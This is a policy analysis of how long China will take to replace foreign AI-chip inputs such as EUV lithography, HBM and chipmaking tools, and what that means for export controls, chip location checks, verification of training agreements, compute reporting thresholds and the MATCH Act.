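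AMEC took about 11 years to match export-controlled American tools and 14 to qualify at the world's leading chipmaker. Chinese toolmakers' sales then grew quickly. Domestic suppliers provided 35% of the equipment that Chinese chipmakers bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Naura became the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment, and its revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was more than four times its revenue for all of 2020.

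These tools still depend on tacit knowledge, but AMEC could hire people who had it. The tools also don't need anything like Zeiss's mirrors. A factory can try a new etcher on an easy step and keep foreign machines for the rest, so early mistakes do less damage. Unlike a toolmaker under embargo, AMEC could also learn from TSMC, whose engineers were better able than anyone in China to find faults in AMEC's tools.

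The sales figures overstate how far China has caught up, because they include tools for old processes. In March 2026 the heads of several leading Chinese chip companies, including Naura, still called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". Tools for inspecting and measuring wafers have a domestic share of 25%, lower than that of etching tools, so the factors that favour etching don't apply to every machine outside lithography.

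### The problem of few cases

Four historical cases can't establish which of six factors matters most, because with six adjustable weights almost any theory can fit four outcomes. The cases also differ in ways the factors leave out, such as whether the country had a planned economy or the leader made mistakes.

The problem is worse for EUV, because only ASML has succeeded. Its success shows that commercial EUV is possible, but we can't estimate from one case how much the time would vary between competent developers. ASML might have been lucky and finished in 23 years what would usually take 30, or it might have been slow.

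Failed programmes would help to answer this, but they leave fewer records. Nikon shipped an EUV machine in late 2008, then delayed further development. In 2010 it promised one for high-volume production by 2014 or 2015, as Silicon Semiconductor reported, but it never delivered that machine. Averaging only the times of finished programmes leaves Nikon out and makes the technology look easier to copy than it is, because the programmes that fail are usually the ones that would have taken longest.

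But followers can skip failed approaches, such as ASML's work with xenon. If ASML spent a quarter of its 23 years on failed approaches, an equally skilled follower would need about 17 years. The true share is unknown, and the follower still has to make the successful approach work. These two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

AI Futures Project and The Substrate mention comparing EUV with a wider class of complex technologies, but consider that class less well defined. Jet engines probably belong in it. Their record makes 20 years or more to copy EUV look normal, which supports the forecasts based on ASML's dates. But researchers often study jet engines because China found them so hard to copy, so they may be an unusually slow example.

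### AI and the 12-year programme

As in AI research, faster design still leaves the experiments to run. If AI makes a share *d* of the work *s* times faster, then:

new time = old time × (1 − *d* + *d* / *s*)

Suppose a programme takes 12 years, and 40% of that time goes to design, software and simulation. If AI makes that part ten times faster, the programme still takes 7.7 years. Even if AI made it instant, the programme would take 7.2 years. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

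The result depends more on how much of the programme is design, software and simulation than on how fast AI does that work. If AI does it ten times faster, the programme takes 9.8 years when the share is 20% and 5.5 years when it is 60%. ASML hasn't published this share for EUV, but 40% may be too high, since most of its work after 2006 went into making a physical machine more productive.

Chip design is mostly computer work, so AI can speed up almost all of it. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that designing a leading chip takes 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million. They gave an AI agent a 219-word description of a simple processor, and in 12 hours, with no further help, it produced a complete layout of the kind designers send to a factory.

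The agent wrote the design, tested each part and compared the whole processor with a trusted simulator, instruction by instruction. When the results differed, it traced the cause and tried again. Once, the processor ran instructions it should have skipped after a jump. The final design reached 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz target, and performed about as well as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011.

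This is a long way from designing an Nvidia chip. The layout measured 70 by 70 micrometres, so more than 160,000 copies would fit on an 800 mm² die. Krishna and colleagues also used an academic model of a 7 nm process and never made the chip. But progress is fast. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), published two months later, describes an agent that designed an accelerator for running AI models in 80 hours.

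Hardware mistakes are expensive even when design is cheap. A single manufacturing attempt can cost tens of millions of dollars, and a software update can't fix a finished chip, so checking often takes more than half of a chip's design budget. AI agents can do much of that checking because they have a simulator to compare against. But no simulator can yet predict with the same confidence whether a new mirror coating will survive a year of tin debris.

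Better chip design also wouldn't let SMIC print finer features. At most, it would help Huawei get more from each transistor.

An engineer at one of Samsung's American chip factories argues in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that physical steps would limit even very capable AI. The engineer guesses that if AI did all office work at ten times human speed, advanced chip capacity would grow 17% to 18% a year instead of 14%. At those rates, the world would have only 8% to 11% more capacity after three years than it would without the AI.

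The engineer points to how long physical work takes. A wafer can spend months in the factory, and some faults in new machines appear only after weeks or months of running. An EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation. Thousands of process steps also affect each other in ways that current models can't predict, so engineers must make real wafers to find out what goes wrong.

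These are one person's guesses about expanding the leading factories rather than copying them, but a follower has to go through the same physical steps. It also has more mistakes to find, so AI that diagnoses faults quickly could help it more than it helps the leader.

### Automated laboratories

The gains could be much larger if AI also changes the physical work. AI Futures Project and The Substrate suggest that better simulation could reduce the number of experiments needed, automated laboratories could run them faster, and AI researchers could learn more from each one. They consider the size of this effect a major uncertainty in their forecasts.

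To see how much this could matter, suppose the 12-year programme consists of 24 six-month rounds, each with 2.4 months of design and 3.6 months of building and testing.

| Assumption | Rounds | Months per round | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | 6.0 | 12 years |
| Design ten times faster | 24 | 3.8 | 7.7 years |
| Simulation also removes a third of the rounds | 16 | 3.8 | 5.1 years |
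| Building and testing also twice as fast | 16 | 2.0 | 2.7 years |

Once design is fast, nearly all the remaining gain comes from doing fewer or quicker physical tests. In an early example from biology, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that GPT-5 had directed an automated laboratory in testing more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%.

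That result depended on tests that were small, inexpensive and easy to run in parallel. Some chipmaking problems allow similar tests. A laboratory could mix hundreds of photoresists or try many temperatures for bonding memory dies, and machines could score the results. But testing EUV photoresists also requires a steady source of EUV light, which is scarce in China.

Other tests are hard to shorten. If engineers want to know whether a light source will run for six months, testing ten at once gives better statistics but still takes six months. A rival to Zeiss would have to automate the polishing and coating of mirrors before it could try many designs. Some faults also appear only when the whole machine runs, so engineers can't find them until the slowest component is ready.

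AI is therefore more likely to take years off the EUV programme than to reduce it to months. The forecast based on China's current prototype has a midpoint of 2038, 12 years from now. If the tenfold speed-up in design were available today and the 40% share were right, the date would move to about 2034. Since neither is certain, 2035 or 2036 is a better guess for the fast case, though a breakthrough in automated experiments could bring that forward again. But ASML can use the same tools, so China might reach 5 nm sooner and still be just as far behind the newest machines.

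## Which parts can safety rules rely on, and until when?

Safety rules can probably rely on AI chips and their inputs until about 2035 in dealings with China, and for longer with countries that aren't building their own. Rules that only count chips or training operations could last longer still, because they don't depend on anyone being short of chips. Training software, data and researchers are much less useful for such rules. Few of the tools these rules need are ready, and some AI researchers expect human-level systems before most of the tools are in regular use.

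### Why scarcity is not enough

Scarcity slows an actor down, whereas leverage means changing what it does. A shortage of HBM limits how many chips Huawei can make, but it does nothing to make a Chinese lab test its models for dangerous abilities. For that, a supplier would have to offer access in return for the tests, find out if the lab skipped them and be able to stop supplying it. The lab would also have to prefer the offer to its alternatives:

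a buyer accepts if: value of foreign input − cost of condition > value of best substitute

Safety conditions on the sale of Nvidia's chips lose leverage long before rival chips catch up. Suppose Nvidia's chips are worth $10 billion to a lab and Huawei's are worth $6 billion. The lab would accept conditions that cost it up to $4 billion. If Huawei's chips improve until they are worth $9 billion, that limit falls to $1 billion. Safety conditions also achieve very little if the buyer's government refuses the chips, and Beijing is still keeping most of the approved H200s out of mainland China.

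*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make an input easier to govern. First, it should be detectable, so that outsiders can find large-scale use. A data centre like the one that trained GPT-4 probably draws more than 100 megawatts, and only about 140 of that size existed in 2023. Second, it should be excludable, meaning that its owner can keep others from using it. The owner of a chip can unplug it, but nobody can recall a published method. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Third, it should be quantifiable, as chips are, because inspectors can count them and look up their speed. They have no comparable measure of talent. Fourth, it should have only a few suppliers, so that a rule has to bind only a few companies.

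| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers | When China can probably replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | High | High | High | High | Late 2030s or early 2040s |
| Immersion DUV machines | High | Medium | High | High | Early or middle 2030s |
| HBM | Medium | Medium | High | High | Around 2030 |
| Advanced packaging | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Already in volume; stacked logic in the mid-2030s |
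| Training software | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Around 2030 |
| Training data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Under two years |
| Skilled people (AI researchers) | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Two or three years |

For software, data and people, the table uses the scores Sastry and colleagues give to algorithms, data and talent. They rate computing power high on all four properties. The table splits computing power into parts and gives each rough scores that allow for smuggled HBM and the immersion machines already in Chinese factories. The inputs that are easiest to govern are also among the slowest to replace, because a large, complex machine from a single supplier is easy to find and hard to copy. In practice, most rules apply to the finished chip, which depends on all the hardware inputs.

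### Limiting who can train the largest models

A government that wants to limit the largest training runs has to control large groups of chips. The number a run needs is:

chips = training operations / (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations, a common legal threshold, takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 has a much lower threshold of about 760 H100s for one site. Its aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to keep companies in countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips. But 760 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, in about four months.

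China probably has enough smuggled chips for several runs of 10²⁶ operations. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. If they all matched the H100 and worked in large clusters, they could support 15 such runs at once. But the estimate is very uncertain, and many of the chips are probably scattered among buyers who couldn't easily link them.

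Trade records account for part of the total. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $30,000 a chip, the difference would be about 107,000 chips. Malaysia is only one route, and Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, also traces purchases by universities. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave senators no number when they asked in December 2026, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

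Export controls therefore can't stop China from training models with 10²⁶ operations. They can limit how many such runs it makes and how much larger its runs get, until Chinese factories have enough memory and their own lithography machines.

Safety rules can't control chips already in China, but they can partly control those in other countries. In May 2026 BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, even at sites elsewhere. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that operators could keep using the chips they had until further notice. The November rule also covers existing data centres that rent to Chinese companies on a large scale.

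Congress may soon make these limits harder to relax. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). McGuire expects the act to pass by the end of 2026 but notes that Chinese firms inside the United States can still buy AI chips without a licence.

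### Granting access on safety conditions

The United States came closest to trading chip access for safety measures in January 2025, with the AI Diffusion Rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes how the rule offered large clusters to buyers and countries that accepted "safety and security mitigations". The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, just before most of it was due to take effect.

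The January 2026 rule on the H200 also has conditions. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there, customer checks and safeguards on remote access. The testing covers the chip's specifications, and none of the listed conditions requires buyers to test their models.

Selling a chip also gives the supplier leverage only once, because the chip keeps working even if the buyer later breaks its promises. Cloud access and servicing are better suited to lasting conditions, since a cloud provider can close an account within a day and lithography machines need regular maintenance. Under the MATCH Act, ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, which would give the US government some leverage over machines sold years ago. In principle, it could allow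 servicing only at factories whose AI customers follow safety rules. That leverage would last until Chinese lithography machines can replace ASML's.

Conditions should work longest on countries with no realistic programme to replace the chips, such as Malaysia or Brazil. They would also work on American labs, which depend on the same chips and have no domestic substitute for TSMC.

### Chip location checks

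Any condition on where chips go needs a way to find them afterwards. The leading proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server at a known place contacts the chip, which replies with its authenticated identity. Since nothing travels faster than light:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

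A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the border in Malaysia.

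CSET judged five kinds of check by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only signal timing and physical inspections passed. Tavenner reports that signal timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every one of more than 10 million simulated scenarios.

Location verification seems fairly cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says Nvidia would only need to update the chips' firmware, and Transformer cites an estimate of under $1 million for the rollout. But the American chip industry's trade group called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia, a member of the group, privately told him it could be done (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

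On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location software, but it gave no start date. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is under 2% of the number Nvidia is likely to ship in 2026 alone.

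The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. A House committee approved it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026), and congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Its details could still make it weak. Rehman, a self-described non-expert, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version allows "periodic" inspections, which owners could prepare for by moving chips. Faisal says the Commerce Department could also settle for inventory monitoring, which CSET found insecure.

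The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the functions the checks would add. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters, replies that the bill requires no kill switch or geofencing. That lowers the risk, but it also means a smuggled chip would keep working after investigators located it.

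The bill would do little about chips already sold. It covers chips that companies export or transfer after the requirement takes effect, which could be up to a year after the bill becomes law. Nvidia could offer the update for older chips too, but a smuggler wouldn't install it.

### Verifying an international agreement

Location checks don't show what a chip is computing, so an agreement to limit large training runs would need more. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international chip registry and ways to monitor workloads without revealing trade secrets. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how these could work together:

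1. Chipmakers report every advanced chip they make, and owners declare where it is.
2. During training, each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters.
3. The developer keeps a record of the training run that explains those fingerprints.
4. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and rerun short pieces of the training to see whether they match.

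Large runs use so many chips that a small sample will usually catch them. If a forbidden run uses a share *f* of the registered chips and inspectors check *n* at random, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the run uses 1% of the chips, inspectors need to check only 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that the run used.

Nobody has used such a system to verify a real agreement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent verification methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They find that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against people trying to defeat it.

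Some proposals set very low limits. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposed capping training at 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took to train. The proposal would also require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100s. A hidden cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the cap.

Verification could still work after China has replaced every foreign input, because it doesn't depend on China being short of chips. But it needs a nearly complete count of the chips, so smuggled ones are a serious problem: an inspector who samples the registry will never find a chip that isn't on it. An agreement would probably have to start with an amnesty for undeclared chips, backed by checks on electricity use. China's own factories would also have to report their output, and undeclared production there would threaten the agreement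 more than old Nvidia chips would.

### Triggering domestic reporting duties

Regulators also use the amount of computing used in training to decide which developers to watch. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. California's SB 53 requires developers above 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. The AI Diffusion Rule used the same 10²⁶ threshold to determine which closed models' parameters needed an export licence, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

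These duties don't depend on any shortage, and chips already sold hardly affect them because they apply to whoever trains the model, even if the chips are rented. Better training methods make them less effective over time by reducing the compute needed to train a capable model. GPT-4 is above the European compute threshold and below the Californian one, while DeepSeek-V3 is below both despite being more capable.

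The European Commission can change its threshold or designate a model below it, and Californian officials have to recommend updates every year. With regular revision, reporting duties could apply to the largest developers indefinitely. Lowering the threshold to keep covering models with a given ability is harder, because the rules would eventually cover universities and small companies.

### What the lead is worth on two forecasts

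The United States could keep a substantial lead in computing power until about 2035, given how long China will likely take to replace memory and lithography. The value of that lead depends on when AI becomes powerful enough for it to matter.

In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028. By this he means an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. The forecasts are for different milestones, so both could be right.

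| Tool | If minimal AGI arrives by the end of 2027 | If full automation arrives in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales and rental | Already working, with leaks | Probably little use against China |
| Location checks | Compulsory only around then, if the bill passes in December 2026 | Most older, untracked chips will be out of use |
| Limits on lithography machines | Too slow to change much | EUV limits might still work |
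| Verification of an agreement | Mostly unbuilt | Enough time to build and test it |
| Reporting thresholds | In force | Useful only after many revisions |

If Legg is right, the lead would last seven or eight years beyond minimal AGI. A country with ten times as many chips could run roughly ten times as many copies of a given model, or slow down for safety tests without losing first place. New limits on lithography machines would hardly affect the outcome, because Chinese factories would keep using the machines they already have.

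If full automation comes in 2040, the lead would run out about five years too early. It would be most useful in negotiations, while China still has something to gain from access. Any rules for 2040 would have to work between countries that can both make their own chips.

Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Together with a median of 2040, that suggests a 20% to 50% chance that the lead would still exist when AI can do nearly all work. So even on the slower forecast, chip limits have a good chance of mattering. Governments can't delay action until they know which forecast is right, because verification takes years to develop and every chip sold without it adds to the stock that inspectors would have to trace.

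### Efficiency gains

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls rest on an outdated idea of what drives AI, because developers now gain so much from better methods. It also predicts that people will get around any single point of control.

If the computing needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a run that takes 29,000 H100s today would take about 1,100 in three years and 40 in six. A hidden stock of chips would also become more useful with age, because even if a tenth of the chips failed every year, better methods would make the remaining ones 2.7 times as capable as the whole stock was the year before.

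But the leaders benefit from better methods too, so at that rate a developer with a tenth as much computing would still be about two years behind. That could be enough time to fix software flaws before attackers have the AI to find them. The delay is much less useful against a danger with no good defence, because a small group could still build the model later. Chatham House itself recommends training-compute thresholds, together with controls on cloud access and on how people use finished models, so its argument is against relying on chips alone.

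### Inference on weaker chips

Using a model takes far fewer chips than training one. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a single server with eight H200s. Chinese chips can run it too. No export control or location check can reliably find one server. Sastry and colleagues accept this and add that developers can often shrink a model to run on cheaper hardware.

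The number of copies of a model that someone can run still depends on chips. A criminal group could run a few agents on one server, but a campaign with a million agents would need large data centres that are easy to detect. For harms that take only one copy, such as help with designing a pathogen, limits on inference come too late. Sastry and colleagues conclude that regulators must also act during development, before anyone can publish or steal the parameters. Training thresholds therefore matter more, but hardware controls can't prevent these harms from dangerous models that people can already download.

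### Controls that serve rivalry

Most supporters of chip controls talk more about beating China than about making AI safe. In a statement from Capitol Releases, Congressman John Moolenaar says the Chip Security Act will "protect American jobs and industry" and deny computing power to adversaries. The one major rule that linked chips to safety conditions is no longer in force, and the US government collects a tariff on the H200s it approves for export. A lead can also make AI less safe if the leader uses it to go faster and the follower cuts corners to catch up.

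The defence is that a tool can serve a purpose its authors didn't intend. Signal timing used to catch smugglers could also help verify a treaty. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports the Chip Security Act partly because regulators could approve more exports if they knew where the chips went. Johnson also connects the November rule to growing concern about AI's role in hacking and bioweapon design.

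That defence is stronger for the technology than for the policy. China is unlikely to trust reports from software that Nvidia controls and American officials can audit, so a treaty would need equipment that both sides can inspect. A lead also gives American developers time for safety work, but none of the three chip bills before Congress, as McGuire and Faisal describe them, would require them to do any.

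## Do restrictions speed up replacement or provoke retaliation?

Restrictions do both. American export controls have probably sped up China's work on its own chipmaking tools, but for the machines that are hardest to build, the time gained is small compared with the years China goes without them. China also retaliated in 2025 by limiting exports of rare earths and magnets, which won it relief from some American chip controls within months. China's rivals will probably need until the early 2030s or later to replace its supply of those materials.

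### The argument about substitutes

In October 2026 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Nvidia has long said the same about AI chips. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

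Both companies lose sales because of the controls, so they have an interest in making this argument, but the mechanism is plausible. A chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its wafers on a Chinese scanner, and for years Chinese chipmakers refused to. A ban gives the domestic toolmaker orders, money and the practice it needs.

Bresnick replies that strict controls would now add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency but would still slow its AI development. China's leaders identified chips as a weakness more than a decade ago and know that Washington can cut off access at any time, so they will keep funding substitutes even when it relaxes the rules. Beijing's behaviour in 2026 supports this. After the United States approved sales of the H200, Beijing held back most imports and told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers.

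Even if controls speed up replacement, China can lose more time than it gains. Serious Chinese work on EUV seems to have started around 2021, two years after the Netherlands let ASML's export licence lapse, so the lapse may well have prompted it. Suppose China therefore got its own EUV machines in 2040 instead of 2050. It would still have gone 21 years without machines it could otherwise have bought.

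Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how far ahead a government is looking. If it worries about what China could do with AI in 2030, the ten-year speed-up comes too late to matter. But if it worries about 2045, the refusal may have backfired, because China would otherwise still depend on ASML.

### What the equipment figures show

The best evidence on substitution comes from figures that China's semiconductor industry association published on where chipmakers buy their tools, as Tom's Hardware reports.

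| Equipment | Chinese suppliers' share of purchases in 2025 |
|---|---|
| All chipmaking tools | 35%, up from about 10% three years earlier |
| Etching and deposition | Above 40% |
| Inspection and measurement | 25% |
| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |

The total beat Beijing's target of 30%. The timing fits Dassen's argument, since the share more than tripled in the three years after the United States restricted advanced tools in October 2022.

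The differences between tools are harder to interpret. ASML could still sell China many immersion machines, and Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese suppliers' low share in lithography could therefore mean that imports held them back, or just that scanners are harder to make. Chinese etching tools had a head start, since AMEC had matched export-controlled American ones by 2015. Chinese suppliers have only a quarter of the market for inspection tools, even though American controls restrict advanced models of those too, which suggests that difficulty matters a great deal.

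A fall in imports may also account for part of the rise. China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 and then cut back. If Chinese toolmakers had sold $14 billion of equipment in both years while total spending fell to $40 billion, their share would have risen from 28% to 35% without any growth in sales. Their sales actually grew quickly, so this explains only some of the increase.

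Chipmakers must now buy at least half of the tools for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, which will make future figures even harder to interpret. The rule came too late to explain the 35% share, but from now on it will raise that share even if American controls have no further effect. A factory could meet the quota with etching, deposition and cleaning tools and still import its scanners, so a ban on ASML's immersion machines would probably still bring Chinese scanner makers some extra orders.

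Extra orders won't help Chinese toolmakers much while Aishengna is short of Japanese components, which the United States and Japan could also restrict. Forcing Chinese chipmakers to use new domestic tools can also slow the chipmakers down, as seems to have happened with CXMT's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Leaders of the Chinese industry don't think demand is enough. The executives who called their tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" in March 2026, including the heads of Naura and YMTC, also asked for national consolidation. People who want government help have reason to stress their weakness, but Naura's chief had little to gain from hiding success because the company was already growing quickly. The state's main chip fund is now putting more of its money into lithography and design software.

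Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so these figures can't show how much of the gain the controls caused. The controls account for 15 of the 25 percentage points gained if Chinese suppliers would have reached 20% anyway, but only five if they would have reached 30%. The domestic-purchase rule itself might not exist without the controls.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act would close gaps between American and allied controls. Republicans and Democrats introduced it in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026.

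The bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools, which etch very deep holes at low temperatures, to anyone in China. It would also restrict exports, servicing and technical support to every factory run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, according to a release from Rep. Baumgartner's office, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*.

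The timetable starts when the president signs the bill:

- **Within 60 days**, American agencies list the tools and Chinese factories that the controls cover, according to the bill's text in the U.S. Congress.
- **Within 90 days**, officials brief Congress on their talks with allies.
- **Within 150 days**, allies adopt matching controls, or the United States extends its own to their companies.
- **Up to 90 days later**, a single extension runs out. Officials can use it only if allies are making clear progress, according to ModernAction, a site that summarises bills.

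If the president signed it in late December 2026, the deadline would fall in May 2027, or August with the extension.

The threat to allied companies rests on the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims control over foreign goods made with American technology. ASML's EUV machine had too few American parts for Washington to block its sale in 2019, but the MATCH Act would cover all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement of the bill by the Washington advocacy group FDD Action.

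ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* stresses that no later president could undo the controls alone, because they would be in statute. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects the White House to keep discretion over how strictly it applies them. Both are probably right, since a president who can't repeal the controls can still grant licences generously or do little to enforce them.

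The bill's supporters have already softened its servicing restrictions. As introduced, the bill required officials to refuse licences to service the listed factories. In the version Faisal described on 4 December, ASML would need American permission but would not face an outright ban.

### Why servicing acts faster than a sales ban

A sales ban only slows the growth of China's stock of machines. Losing service reduces what the existing machines can do:

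output = machines × hours each one runs × wafers an hour × yield

China has more than 300 DUV machines, according to an estimate reported by IO+, and imported about 45 a year from 2021 to 2024. At that rate, a sales ban would leave it with about 300 machines after a year instead of about 345, or 13% fewer. If a lack of parts and ASML engineers also cut the share of time the machines run from 90% to 70%, output from the existing machines would fall by 22%. These running times are only illustrative, but they show that losing maintenance could reduce output more within a year than losing new machines.

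AI chips would probably suffer first, because they are made with multipatterning, which tolerates less drift in a scanner's alignment than printing 28 nm chips does. Chinese companies can prepare for a sales ban by buying scanners during the 150 days. They can also stockpile spare parts, but not software updates or an engineer's help with a new fault.

Chinese factories already use outside engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running. Critics cited by IO+ say chipmakers could also take apart and copy scanners that ASML no longer maintains.

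A partial precedent suggests the damage may not last. In October 2022 American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from the flash memory maker YMTC. The company laid off about a tenth of its staff early in 2023, but later that year TechInsights found an advanced new YMTC chip in a product on sale. Flash memory needs less precise lithography than AI chips do, so SMIC might recover more slowly.

A complete withdrawal of service could also be used as leverage only once, because after Chinese engineers learned to maintain the machines, threatening to withdraw service again would achieve nothing. One advantage of the softer version, in which officials renew or refuse licences, is that they can keep making the threat.

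### Dutch objections and the December vote

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Netherlands has itself restricted exports of some DUV machines since 2023. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains, partly to persuade Congress that further pressure was unnecessary.

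The bill could also put up to $9 billion at risk for ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because of the bill (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). Agreement would still cost ASML less than it would have two years ago, when China accounted for 41% of its system sales.

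The bill had looked unlikely to pass until November 2026, when new revelations about smuggled Nvidia chips helped its supporters. Congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). According to Faisal, Scott's approval was the last they needed.

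The vote is due later in December, but IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considers the bill too broad and thinks it could slip to next year. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. That might only delay the bill, since the sponsors include Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim, whose party takes control of both houses in January.

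### Which governments have to agree

The United States can't deny most of these inputs to China alone, because a ban works only if every capable supplier follows it.

| Input | Main suppliers | Governments a ban needs |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Etching and deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
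| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced logic and packaging | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| AI chip designs | Nvidia, AMD | United States |

If the United States alone restricts etching tools, for example, Lam Research loses orders that Tokyo Electron can take, and China loses much less than Lam does. But a chip needs all of these inputs, so the allies don't have to agree on every one. A ban on immersion lithography machines that the Netherlands and Japan both enforced would limit China's AI chips even if South Korea sold China unlimited memory.

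The foreign direct product rule lets the United States impose controls without its allies' agreement, at least for a while. But forcing compliance gives foreign suppliers a reason to design American parts out of their machines, and gives their governments a reason to enforce the rules half-heartedly. The bill itself describes a diplomatic agreement, with incentives for allies, as the most sustainable solution.

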